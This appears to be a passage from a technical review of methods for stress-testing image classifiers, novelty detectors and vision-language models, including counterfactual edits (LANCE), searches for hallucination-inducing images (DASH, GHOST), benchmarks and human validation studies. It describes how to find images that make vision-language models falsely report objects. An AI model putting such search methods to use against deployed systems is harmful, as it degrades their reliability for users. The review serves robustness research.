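The language model in step 2 is a small version of LLaMA, which Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 600 caption edits from GPT-3.5. Each edit changes the caption's subject, its object, an adjective, the background or the kind of picture (for example, from a photo to a sketch).

Inversion alone does not recover the photograph exactly, because strong guidance from the caption pushes the picture off course when the model runs forwards again. At each step, Stable Diffusion combines an estimate based on the caption with one based on an empty prompt. LANCE adjusts the numbers ∅_k that represent the empty prompt at step k to minimise

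‖z_{k−1} − S(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖²,

where c is the original caption, z_{k−1} is the partly denoised image recorded during the backward run, and S gives the image that the forward step produces from the current one, ẑ_k. This keeps the forward run close to the path that leads back to the photograph.

LANCE also copies Stable Diffusion's attention maps from the original into the new run to preserve the layout. A new background needs less copying than a new breed of dog, so LANCE tries six settings, which copy some of the maps for 40% to 90% of the steps.

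### Filtering the captions and the pictures

The caption filter is meant to keep the label correct after an edit. It compares the meaning of the new words with the true label and rejects the edit if they are too similar. For a photograph labelled "dog", this blocks a change from "dog" to "cat". The filter also rejects edits that hardly change the meaning. In a hand check of 500 caption edits, it caught 98.4% of those it should have rejected. However, it compares only words, so it can miss an edit that removes the labelled object indirectly. For the ImageNet class "space bar", it let through a change from "typewriter" to "painting", which removes the space bar along with the typewriter.

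The image filter checks whether the picture changed in the same way as the caption. It uses CLIP directional similarity,

φ = (E_I(x′) − E_I(x)) · (E_T(c′) − E_T(c)) / (|E_I(x′) − E_I(x)| · |E_T(c′) − E_T(c)|),

where x and x′ are the old and new pictures, c and c′ are the old and new captions, and E_I and E_T are CLIP's lists of numbers for pictures and text. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. (The paper prints one minus this quantity but keeps pictures that score above a threshold, which makes sense only for the cosine itself.)

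Suppose each of CLIP's lists had only two numbers, and changing "huskies" to "schnauzers" moved the caption's list by (0.3, 0.4). If the picture's list moved by (0.4, 0.3), the similarity between the two moves would be 0.24 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.96, well above LANCE's threshold of 0.2. If it moved by (0.4, −0.3), the similarity would be zero, and LANCE would discard the picture.

The cosine doesn't measure the size of a change, so LANCE also requires the new picture to stay fairly similar to the old one and to match the new caption better than the old caption. None of these conditions directly checks that the sled is still there.

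### Why unedited reconstructions matter

Prabhu and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. LANCE produced 781 edited pictures. The table gives the share of pictures that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Unedited reconstructions | Random word changes | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
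| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

For the reconstructions, LANCE inverted each photograph and regenerated it with its original caption. Classifier accuracy barely changed on these images, so traces left by the diffusion model do not explain the drop.

This control does not cover damage from the editing itself, because reconstructions stay much closer to the original (FID 13.6) than LANCE edits do (FID 55.4). The random word changes show that damage better. They altered the pictures nearly as much as LANCE did (FID 51.6), but ResNet-50 lost only one percentage point on them. For CLIP, they account for 6.1 of the 8.0 points lost, so most of its drop may have little to do with LANCE's choice of edits.

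The comparison has two other weaknesses. LANCE produced more edited pictures for some classes than for others. Swimming caps, for example, had many edits and were among the hardest classes to recognise, so part of the drop may come from a different mix of classes. Also, ImageNet has separate classes for schnauzers, so a classifier that answers "schnauzer" has named something in the picture. When any of the classifier's five best guesses counted, ResNet-50's accuracy fell only 2.9 points, from 95.8% to 93.0%.

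Prabhu and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 failed on the schnauzers because few training photographs showed schnauzers pulling sleds. But its confidence in "dog sled" also fell for other breeds that often pull sleds. Either the classifier relies on huskies in particular, or the edits also changed something besides the breed, perhaps the harness or the sled.

### Is it still a dog sled?

Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited pictures and judged the original label still plausible for 95% of them. On scales from 1 to 5, the pictures averaged 4.2 for realism, 4.5 for changing only what the edit required and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. Background changes scored lowest on carrying out the edit, at 3.3, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

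The drops in accuracy are small enough that a 5% rate of wrong labels could explain much of them. ResNet-50's measured drop was 5.8 points. If it normally gets 80% of pictures right and gets none of the invalid ones "right", wrong labels alone would account for 4 of those points. This is the worst case, but the reconstructions cannot rule it out because they don't change what the picture shows.

Prabhu and colleagues describe five kinds of bad edit:

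- The caption clashes with the label, as in "purple howler monkey".
- The caption change has no visible meaning, such as turning a "photo" into a "video".
- The picture is badly drawn, for instance with part of a limb missing.
- The edit removes the labelled object, as when a typewriter becomes a stapler and loses its space bar.
- The edit brings unrequested changes with it. When a "woman" became a "middle-aged woman" in a picture labelled "miniskirt", her clothes changed too.

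The last kind is easy to overlook because the picture can look natural. It also defeats the purpose of the edit, since the classifier may be reacting to the clothes instead of the age. People would still call the purple monkey a howler monkey, so a classifier should too, but it is debatable whether a novelty detector should accept it.

### When a new background changes the object

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, tested whether LANCE's background edits leave the object unchanged. They applied LANCE to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and average accuracy across seven classifiers fell from 97.7% to 85.4%. They then masked the background in both sets. If the edits had changed only the background, average accuracy should now have been the same for both, but it was 84.4% for the originals and 71.6% for the edited pictures.

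The gap is about as large with the background hidden as with it visible, so damage to the object could explain most of what looked like sensitivity to backgrounds. Some of the gap with the background hidden may instead come from the mask, which can cut off part of an object that has moved slightly.

Malik and colleagues protect the object by marking its outline with a segmentation model and using a diffusion model to repaint only the area outside it. This works only when the outline is accurate, so from 15,000 photographs with a clear boundary between object and background, they kept the 5,505 with good outlines.

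Repainting lowers accuracy even when the scene is supposed to stay much the same. When the prompt was simply a caption of the original photograph, accuracy on the same 1,000 photographs fell to 91.1%. With the most damaging of four prompts for textured backgrounds, it fell to 81.6%. If the caption version is treated as a rough control, the texture accounts for about 9.5 points of the 16-point drop.

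The choice of generator can also favour a particular classifier. When the prompt was just the name of the class, CLIP's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.6%. Malik and colleagues suspect this is because the diffusion model uses CLIP's text encoder.

Unedited photographs can help show whether an edit has exposed a genuine weakness. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) used a crude edit, covering people with grey boxes in photographs of tennis rackets. A classifier trained to recognise rackets changed its answer 63% of the time. The boxes themselves might have caused this, but the classifier seems to have relied on people in unedited photographs too, because it recognised 86.6% of rackets when people were present and only 41.2% when they were not.

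### How reliable are edits in 2026?

Image editors have improved since LANCE, and so have the automatic checks. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models that explain their answers. If a model answers that a sport is rugby and gives the oval ball as its reason, an image editor replaces the ball with a round one. A program then checks where the picture changed, and the model has to answer again.

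1. A language model reads the editing instruction and names the target object.
2. A detector and a segmentation model mark the object's outline, in the edited picture if the object is new and in the original otherwise.
3. The program lines up the two pictures and marks every pixel whose colour or local structure has clearly changed.
4. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and less than 30% of those outside it.

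Edits that fail get one more attempt, which rescues about a fifth of them.

The limit on changes outside the outline is generous. Suppose the dogs fill 20% of the sled photograph and the sled fills 10%. Changing every pixel of the sled would alter only 12.5% of the area outside the dogs, so the edit would pass even if the sled had vanished. The program also does not check what the object has become, so huskies that turned into wolves would be accepted as schnauzers.

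Nevertheless, its verdicts on 128 edits matched those of two human annotators 89.8% and 95.3% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach, though, because most of the edits were good. One annotator accepted at least 112 of them, so a program that accepted every edit would have agreed with that annotator at least 87.5% of the time.

Reliability also depends on what the edit changes. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to make pictures that defy expectations, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. They kept a picture only if two annotators, who didn't know the intended answer, both chose that answer and approved the picture's quality. The annotators accepted 90% of changes to a sign's shape and 89% of changes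 to an animal's colour, but only 51% of changes to the direction an object faced, 39% of changes to two objects' relative positions, and 36% of changes to the number of legs. Overall, 510 of 936 pictures passed.

Some of the rejected pictures were merely blurred or ambiguous. Even so, without this filtering, most pictures in the leg-counting test would have been unsuitable, and many of the supposed errors would have come from the editor.

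Wang and colleagues also regenerated their ordinary pictures with Gemini, so that a model could not do worse on the edited pictures just because they came from a generator. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) likewise includes controls processed in the same way as its edited pictures.

### Turning the edits on a novelty detector

The same edits can test a novelty detector, but the correct response depends on which part of the picture changes. Edits to the background alone test for false alarms, and edits that replace the familiar object with an unknown one test for misses. The example here is a traffic sign detector that flags scores above 0.45, with invented scores for four pictures.

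| Picture | Correct response | Novelty score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a stop sign | Accept | 0.30 | Correct |
| Unedited reconstruction | Accept | 0.36 | Correct |
| The same sign in a snowy street | Accept | 0.52 | False alarm |
| A cat in place of the sign, same street | Flag | 0.41 | Miss |

The reconstruction suggests that processing alone adds 0.06 to the score. Without that increase, the snowy sign would score about 0.46, only just a false alarm, and the cat about 0.35, an even clearer miss. When processing raises the score, it exaggerates false alarms and hides misses. If it smooths the picture and makes it look more familiar, it lowers the score and has the opposite effect.

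Comparing the two edits would show whether a detector responds to the object or the setting. Yang and colleagues had to use different photographs for this comparison, but editing can place the cat and the stop sign on the same street.

LANCE's filters would need changes to find inputs that slip past novelty detectors, because the edited photograph must not contain any inliers. If the inliers are the ImageNet classes, the new object can't be a schnauzer, because that is one of the classes. In a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, replacing only the sled isn't enough, because huskies are also an ImageNet class.

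*ImageNet-E* (2023) ran an experiment close to the false-alarm test. It changed the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs and ran two novelty detectors, Energy and GradNorm, on the results. However, it used the detectors to judge the edits, taking their scores as evidence that the pictures still resembled ordinary ImageNet photographs. People would have to check the pictures independently before using them to test the detectors.

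### Unknown objects on the road

Leftover inliers are not a problem in road scenes if the detector scores each pixel separately, because it should flag the pixels of a wild animal on the road and accept those of the cars around it. To test such detectors, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, added 25 kinds of unknown object, including animals, rubbish bags and cardboard boxes, to real street photographs.

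De Jorge and colleagues' program finds the road, picks a random area on it and has Stable Diffusion paint the object there. A segmentation model then outlines the object, which provides the correct label for each pixel. If the model can't find the object, the program discards the picture. Otherwise, it blends the object into the original photograph, leaving most of the scene untouched. The researchers also painted in familiar things, such as cars and people, so that a detector could not succeed just by spotting synthetic pixels.

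They added the same kinds of object to three collections: Cityscapes, which the detectors were trained on; IDD, from Indian roads; and ACDC, which includes fog, snow and night scenes. The table gives the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown objects' pixels. These are false alarms, whereas FPR@95 as defined earlier counts misses.

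| Detector | Outliers used in training | Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | None | 13.1% | 12.0% | 26.7% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Objects cut from other photographs | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| RPL | None | 44.9% | 61.4% | 79.0% |
| RPL | Objects cut from other photographs | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

A third detector, RbA, trained without outliers, went from 3.7% on Cityscapes to 90.0% on ACDC. The unknown objects scored high in all three collections. The detectors did worse on ACDC mainly because ordinary pixels scored higher in less familiar settings. In one night scene, for example, Mask2Anomaly gave the dark sky a high score.

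De Jorge and colleagues conclude that tests for unknown objects should use scenes like those in the training data, since developers will deploy these systems in places the data covers well. Such tests isolate missed objects, but they don't show how a detector behaves in unfamiliar conditions. A car trained on clear days will eventually drive in fog, and a detector that flags most of the road there is of little use.

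They also trained the detectors on painted-in objects and tested them on photographs of real objects left on roads. Switching from cut-out to painted-in objects reduced false alarms from 13.1% to 9.2% for Mask2Anomaly, from 3.2% to 1.6% for RPL and from 8.7% to 3.3% for RbA. The painted objects must share useful features with real ones. But on another collection, whose scenes look less like Cityscapes, the same switch raised RPL's false alarms from 18.1% to 46.8%.

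The test probably makes misses look rarer than they are. The program discards pictures in which the segmentation model can't find the new object, which may remove well-camouflaged objects that a novelty detector is also likely to overlook. It also chooses objects and positions at random. A search could instead try many objects and positions in the same street and keep the picture in which the detector gives the unknown object the lowest score, but people would have to confirm that the object is visible.

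## From generated images to real ones that fool vision-language models

If a generator paints a rubbish bag into a real street photograph and a system fails on the result, the cause may be a flaw in the painted pixels. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) avoids this problem by using generated pictures only as search queries. It looks for existing photographs that resemble the generated picture and reports a failure only if the system gets those photographs wrong.

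They tested vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, and used no novelty detector. They looked for object hallucination, in which the model answers that an object is in the image when it isn't.

DASH builds on two earlier projects by the same group, both on image classifiers. Spurious ImageNet collected real photographs that contain something associated with a class but not the class itself, such as a hummingbird feeder without a hummingbird. DiG-IN adjusted the inputs of a diffusion model to generate images that push a classifier towards a chosen output. DASH uses a search like DiG-IN's to find real photographs like those in Spurious ImageNet.

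### A false "yes" compared with a miss

For each picture, DASH asks the model whether it can see a certain object, such as a dam, and tells it to answer only yes or no. For that question, the model acts as a detector whose inliers are pictures of dams, accepting a picture by answering "yes" and flagging it by answering "no". A photograph of a river without a dam is an outlier, so answering "yes" to it is a miss. A search can use the model's probability of answering "no" as a novelty score to lower.

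A novelty detector should flag inputs unlike its training data, but a photograph of a river resembles the training data of a model that learned from pictures of almost everything. The same photograph would count as an inlier if the question were about rivers. A false "yes" is therefore a failure to recognise what a picture shows, and it is little evidence of how the model would respond to something unfamiliar.

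A vision-language model's answer also depends on the question, which a novelty detector never receives. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked InternVL-3.5-14B about things that were not in the picture. The model correctly answered no about 80% of the time when the question named a single absent object, but only about 20% of the time when the question gave a longer description that was accurate except for one detail. On a second collection of pictures, the rate fell from about 58% to 15%. Some false "yes" answers therefore come from a tendency to agree with the question. DASH keeps its question short and fixed, which limits this effect but cannot remove it.

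### From 50 queries to clusters of photographs

The simpler version of the method, DASH-LLM, works as follows for the object "dam".

1. A language model writes 50 queries describing scenes that contain no dam but might make the model report one. An invented example is "a wide river below a concrete road bridge".
2. Each query retrieves the photographs with the most similar CLIP features from ReLAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images from the web.
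3. The vision-language model answers the question for each photograph, and an object detector called OWLv2 looks for a dam. The photograph is a success if the model answers yes and OWLv2 finds nothing.
4. Each success becomes a query itself and retrieves its nearest neighbours, which go through the same two checks.
5. The program groups the successes into clusters of similar pictures.

The fourth step separates systematic errors from flukes. If the model reports a dam in one photograph of a terraced hillside, anything in that photograph could be the cause, but if it does so in dozens of them, the cause is probably something that terraced hillsides have in common.

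The second version, DASH-OPT, adds a search before the retrieval. A diffusion model turns the query into a picture x, and the search adjusts the diffusion model's numerical inputs to reduce two losses:

L_VLM = −log p_VLM(yes | x, question),

L_det = −log(1 − p_det(dam | x)).

The first loss is small when the vision-language model is confident that the answer is yes, and the second is small when the object detector is confident that there is no dam. The table shows three invented pictures with the sum of the two losses for each.

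| Generated picture | Model's probability of "yes" | Detector's probability of a dam | L_VLM | L_det | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River below a bridge, before the search | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| An actual dam | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| Bridge with a pale, stepped wall | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With the first loss alone, the actual dam would score better than the stepped wall, so the search would tend to generate dams. The second loss serves the same purpose as the extra classifier in Song and colleagues' GAN search, where the classifier had to keep recognising the intended digit.

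The gradient has to pass through the vision-language model, the object detector and the generator, so all three must fit in memory together. DASH-OPT therefore uses a distilled diffusion model, which is trained to produce in one step roughly what an ordinary diffusion model produces in many steps.

A badly drawn picture does less harm here than in the earlier attacks, where every invalid picture was a false report of a failure. If the generator draws a dam after all, the picture retrieves photographs of dams, which OWLv2 should reject. This wastes a query, but the program does not record an error.

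### What the search found

Augustin and colleagues searched for 380 objects with three models, PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 images, an average of about 17 clusters per object for each model, with 50 images per cluster.

DASH-OPT found more errors than DASH-LLM, and stranger ones. In one case, a model mistook beads for a leopard. If asked for scenes that suggest a leopard but don't contain one, a language model would more likely propose savannahs or zoo enclosures, because beads resemble a leopard only in their pattern. A search that evolves prompts from word lists could have found this error only if someone had put beads on a list.

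The total is roughly 0.02% of the collection, but that is not an error rate. The program never showed the models most of the collection, and it chose the photographs it did show them because they seemed likely to cause errors. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary user would get a false "yes".

The photographs do show that the errors don't depend on a generator's flaws. The pictures existed before the search began, and anyone could upload one to a chatbot. Metzen and colleagues, by contrast, had to collect photographs by hand to confirm their snowplough error. "Real" is a slightly loose term, since web collections also contain drawings, advertisements and computer graphics.

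Using real photographs still doesn't establish what causes the model's answer. The pictures in a cluster may share a background or a camera angle as well as the beads, and any of these could be the cause. A counterfactual edit that replaced only the beads would help to tell them apart.

### Is there really no dam?

Web photographs don't come with reliable lists of the objects in them, so somebody has to check that the object is absent. People inspected a sample of the images from DASH and found that 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. If the sample is representative, about 49,000 of the 950,000 images contain the object, about 74,000 are ambiguous and about 827,000 are valid.

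The older benchmark POPE has a similar problem. Its questions are about whether certain objects appear in photographs from COCO, a collection labeled for 80 kinds of object, and some of those labels are wrong. As with the GAN's badly drawn digits, a few wrong labels can account for much of the apparent error.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), two of the researchers behind DASH, re-annotated POPE in *RePOPE*. They corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions, which noticeably changed the ranking of the models. A later paper, *SpecLook* (2026), describes a method that sometimes answers after a single view of the picture and sometimes examines it further. Of 234 single-view answers that POPE marks as wrong, RePOPE's labels make 137 right and drop 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 (24%) as errors. The system had classified all 234 answers as safe to give without another look, which may be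 why so few of them were real mistakes.

### What the object detector removes

DASH has a low rate of invalid images partly because it sets OWLv2 cautiously, discarding a photograph on even weak evidence that the object is present. As a result, it also loses some genuine errors.

Suppose a query retrieves 20 photographs and the vision-language model reports a dam in nine of them. Three of the nine do show a dam, and the other six are errors. Two of those six show a long concrete wall beside water, which OWLv2 also detects as a dam. OWLv2 therefore discards the three dams and both walls, leaving four valid finds, whereas a person would have kept all six errors.

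The discarded errors are the ones that the vision-language model and the object detector share, so they are probably not typical. They are likely to include the closest lookalikes, which might also fool other models. The remaining images over-represent cases in which only the vision-language model fails. The retrieved photographs could therefore contain more than 950,000 errors, even excluding the invalid images.

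The questions in *FINER* show the same trade-off. A language model proposed false descriptions of each picture, and a large vision-language model then had to pick the true description from a list of five. If it confidently picked a false one, a filter rewrote that description. In one picture, the supposedly absent object was "ground", which was plainly visible, so replacing the description was correct. In another, the false description placed one car behind a second car. This was a valid test item that the large model got wrong, but the filter replaced it too.

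Xiao and colleagues accept this loss because they mainly want to remove descriptions that are true. That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark but a worse one for finding the most convincing picture that gets past a system, since the filter may remove that picture. Human judges could review a sample of the discarded photographs to estimate how many genuine errors they contain.

### Stopping at the generated picture

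Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, describe the closest successor to DASH, which leaves out the retrieval and reports the generated pictures themselves. It starts from a real photograph without the object and converts it to CLIP features c₀. The search then looks for new features c that minimise

−log p(yes | question, Π(c)) + λ_clip · cos(c, c_object) + λ_reg · ‖c − c₀‖².

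The first term rewards a false "yes". The second penalises similarity to CLIP's features for phrases such as "a photo of a knife", so that the search doesn't simply add a knife, and the third keeps the result near the original photograph. The function Π is a small network trained to predict the vision-language model's image features from CLIP's. It lets the search run without generating a picture at every step, so GHOST takes around ten seconds per starting photograph and is about five times as fast as DASH.

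Once the predicted probability of "yes" is high enough, a diffusion model adds noise to the original photograph and removes it again, guided by c. It makes up to four attempts. A picture counts as a success if the vision-language model answers yes and OWLv2 does not find the object in question. In one example, the stem of a banana on a plate now looks like the edge of a knife, and several models report a knife.

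For the model Qwen2.5-VL, this worked for 2,816 of 9,423 photographs (29.9%). Yazdan Parast and colleagues also ran DASH on 118,000 COCO photographs, where DASH-LLM found 57 errors and DASH-OPT found 42. They therefore give DASH a success rate of 0.1%, but this rate and the 29.9% measure different things, because 118,000 is the size of the collection, not the number of attempts, and DASH can only find existing photographs. They acknowledge that DASH's designers meant it for a far larger collection.

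The COCO figures also suggest that DASH-OPT needs a large collection of images. It found more than DASH-LLM in five billion images but slightly fewer in COCO's 118,000. The difference on COCO is small enough to be chance, but a small collection is also less likely to contain a real counterpart to a strange generated picture.

Forty people looked at the GHOST pictures and gave more than 3,000 answers. They judged the object absent in 86.3% of answers for pictures made against Qwen2.5-VL and 89% for those made against LLaVA-NeXT. Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare this with the 87% of DASH images that were neither invalid nor ambiguous, but the GHOST figures are shares of answers, while the DASH figure is a share of images. An 86% share of answers could mean that every picture is slightly doubtful, with about one viewer in seven seeing the object, or that one picture in seven plainly shows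 it and the rest are fine. In the first case, three independent judges would all agree that the object is absent in only about 64% of pictures, so a unanimity rule like that of the bird-or-bicycle contest would reject more than a third of them.

GHOST images generated to fool Qwen2.5-VL also fooled six other models 58.6% to 72.0% of the time, including GPT-4o at 66.5%. Some of this transfer may come from images in which people also saw the object. Using these images to search for real photographs, as DASH does with its own generated images, would show how much of the weakness extends to real photographs.

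### The benchmark DASH-B

Augustin and colleagues used some of the images they found to build a fixed test, DASH-B, which covers 70 objects. It has 1,341 images that lack the object in question but cause hallucinations and 1,341 that contain it, so a model that always answers yes would score 50%.

The table shows part of their leaderboard, with its figures for images without the object converted to rates of false "yes" answers.

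| Model | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when the object is absent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95.7% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 90.1% | 39.8% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 97.8% | 42.7% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 97.8% | 49.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 96.8% | 59.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 97.7% | 73.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna version | 96.9% | 89.6% |

PaliGemma-3B was one of the three models used in the original search, so its high rate partly reflects how the images were found. The same applies to two of the three LLaVA-NeXT versions on the leaderboard, whose rates run from 63.0% to 89.6%. GPT-4o mini and the InternVL models were not used in the search, so their false answers show that many of the errors transfer to other models. Larger models are not reliably more resistant, since the largest InternVL2.5 model gives more false answers than the one with a third as many parameters.

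As a detector of one object at a time, GPT-4o mini accepts 95.7% of inliers and 23.0% of outliers, which is close to an FPR@95 of 23%. The rate on ordinary photographs would be much lower, because these outliers were selected for having fooled some model. LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B scores well in the last column for a very small model, but it also answers "no" more often when the object is present. Comparing the models at a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers would distinguish better recognition from a tendency to answer "yes" less often.

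Xiao and colleagues tested newer models in 2026. The table gives accuracy, and the last column shows the effect of extra training against hallucination.

| Model | POPE | RePOPE | DASH-B | DASH-B after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.0% | 93.8% | 79.0% | 76.3% (RLAIF-V) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 92.4% | 74.6% | 76.6% (FINER-Tuning) |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.6% | 91.5% | 68.3% | 74.5% (FINER-Tuning) |
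| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 88.2% | 92.3% | 58.0% | 57.4% (FINER-Tuning) |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5% | 91.8% | 55.8% | 61.3% (FINER-Tuning) |

Of the five models, InternVL-3.5-14B is the best on POPE and the worst on DASH-B, where it does little better than a model that always answers yes. Much of this conflict disappears with RePOPE, which corrects POPE's labels. The DASH-B ranking has a correlation of −0.8 with the POPE ranking but 0.7 with the RePOPE ranking. Five models are too few to establish the size of either correlation, but the change of sign suggests that POPE's wrong labels hid some of what DASH-B measures.

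A newer version doesn't guarantee improvement either. InternVL-3.5-8B scored 68.3% in these tests, while its predecessor InternVL2.5-8B has 71.7% on the DASH-B leaderboard. All five are fairly small models with downloadable weights. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, which appear to have no published DASH-B results. *DO-Bench* (2026), which separately varies the hints in the question and the visibility of the object within the same scene, offers some indirect evidence from other open and closed models. Larger models and stronger vision components often made objects easier to recognise, but misleading hints could still override what the picture showed, and the strength of this effect varied widely between model families.

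### Training on the failures

Developers can train a model on the photographs that fooled it. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on the DASH images that had fooled it. The model then hallucinated less but performed somewhat worse elsewhere.

The risk is that the model simply learns to answer no. When Xiao and colleagues trained InternVL-3.5-8B to imitate correct answers to questions about absent things only, its accuracy on RePOPE fell from 91.5% to 69.1%. Adding questions about things that were present raised it to 92.2%. The damage also depends on the training method. When they trained the model to prefer the right answer over a wrong one, instead of imitating the right answer, accuracy rose to 93.1% even with questions about absent things alone.

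DASH includes pictures with the object for this reason, but it takes them from COCO and takes the pictures without the object from the web. A model could therefore learn to answer by recognizing which collection a picture came from. Yazdan Parast and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem by generating both kinds of picture with the same diffusion model. Their training raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on POPE from 88.7 to 93.2. Its score on general questions about pictures was almost unchanged, going from 89.5 to 89.4, and its captioning score fell from 72.8 to 71.5.

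Training against one kind of hallucination does not always help with another. RLAIF-V trains a model on another model's ratings of answers. It raised OmniLMM's score on HaloQuest, a test with free-form answers, from 39.9 to 62.4, but lowered its accuracy on DASH-B by 2.7 percentage points. FINER-Tuning improved three models' performance on DASH-B but slightly lowered LLaVA-NeXT's.

### Retrieving misses for a novelty detector

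The same pipeline could search for real photographs that contain no inlier but that a novelty detector still accepts. The novelty score f(x) would replace the first loss. No one seems to have published such a study.

For a traffic-sign system, the object detector only has to look for traffic signs. If it finds none in an image that the novelty detector accepts, that image is a candidate miss. With ImageNet's thousand classes as the inliers, a cautious setting for the object detector can discard many valid outliers. If it wrongly reported each class in one photograph in a thousand, and these errors were independent, it would discard about 63% of them.

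Searching for images that slip past a fast novelty detector may not require the generator. One graphics processor could score five billion small images in about ten days at the speed of Yoon and colleagues' fastest detectors. The photographs with the lowest novelty scores would then go to the object detector and, after that, to human judges. Generated queries are more useful for slow systems, such as large vision-language models, and for choosing which parts of a huge collection to score first.

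## How people check whether a reported failure is real

Every search returns a picture that a system is claimed to have got wrong, and a person has to look at it to confirm the error. Studies have asked people what a picture shows, whether it is unambiguous, whether it looks real, and whether it lies outside every known class. A picture can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose a search returns a generated picture of a Galápagos fur seal on a beach, and the inliers are the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K.

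| Question | Answer | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What does it show? | A fur seal on a beach | A classifier gave a wrong label |
| Is it unambiguous? | No, many people would say "sea lion" | The classifier made a mistake that people would not make |
| Does it look real? | Mostly, but one flipper is smudged | An attacker could pass it off as a photograph |
| Is it outside every known class? | No, "seashore" is an ImageNet class | A novelty detector missed an outlier |

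If a picture contains a known class other than a sea lion, a novelty detector is right to accept it even when the classifier wrongly labels it "sea lion". This holds at least under the rule that Bitterwolf and colleagues apply, which counts a picture as novel only if no known class appears in it, even in the background.

The result of a check can depend heavily on what people are asked. Riccio and Tonella had 220 crowd workers judge pictures from five tools, including the two described earlier that search inside generative models. For house numbers, the workers picked one of the ten digits or answered that the picture showed no house number. Averaged over the five tools, 81% of the pictures were recognisable house numbers, but only 38% of the recognisable ones still showed the intended digit. Someone who asked only whether each picture showed a house number would have accepted most of the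 false reports as real.

Workers checking the ImageNet pictures, which were all meant to show pizza, could answer "pizza", the classifier's own answer, another real object, or no real object. These options are enough to confirm that a classifier misclassified a pizza, but not that a novelty detector missed an outlier, because "another real object" covers the other 998 known classes as well as everything unknown.

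### Do the pictures look real?

Many attack papers claim that people would not notice anything odd about the altered pictures. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues tested this for six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier, which had no novelty detector. Three attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. The originals were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed a single known object and were correctly labelled by the classifier. Each of the 346 participants judged one attack.

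1. The participant takes a colour-blindness test and has to get all five plates right.
2. The participant sees six pairs of pictures and has to spot the altered one in at least five.
3. The participant rates 50 unaltered photographs and 50 successful attack pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").
4. Six attention checks appear among these pictures. Three are badly corrupted photographs, and three contain a written instruction to give a certain rating. Anyone who fails two is excluded.

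The preliminary checks removed many people. Of the 128 invited for the first attack, 17 failed the colour test, although all had declared normal colour vision. Some were probably just careless.

To show that an attack is unnoticeable, researchers have to show that people give altered and unaltered pictures nearly the same average rating. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it may miss a real difference when there are too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which assumes the averages differ by more than 0.2 points unless the data rule that out.

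| Attack | Type | Photographs on which it fooled the classifier | Average rating, unaltered | Average rating, altered | Altered pictures that GPT-4o recognised as altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29.5% |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89.1% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61.4% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 88.7% |
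| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90.2% |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 94.7% |

No attack passed the equivalence test. Failing the test does not by itself prove that people noticed the changes, but the size of the rating differences does. Even for AdvPP, the most convincing attack, the average ratings differ by 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance.

The unaltered photographs also got lower ratings when they appeared among AdvPP or ACA pictures. People who cannot easily spot the fakes start to doubt the real pictures too, so a rating is hard to interpret without the unaltered photographs' rating from the same session.

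The participants did not say what the pictures showed, so the study cannot show whether the original labels still applied. ACA, for example, produces essentially new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, and some may have lost the original object despite ACA's fairly good ratings. A photograph with lurid colours is easy to spot as altered but may still be a good test of a classifier. Riccio and Tonella make the same distinction with a digitally altered dog, which can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

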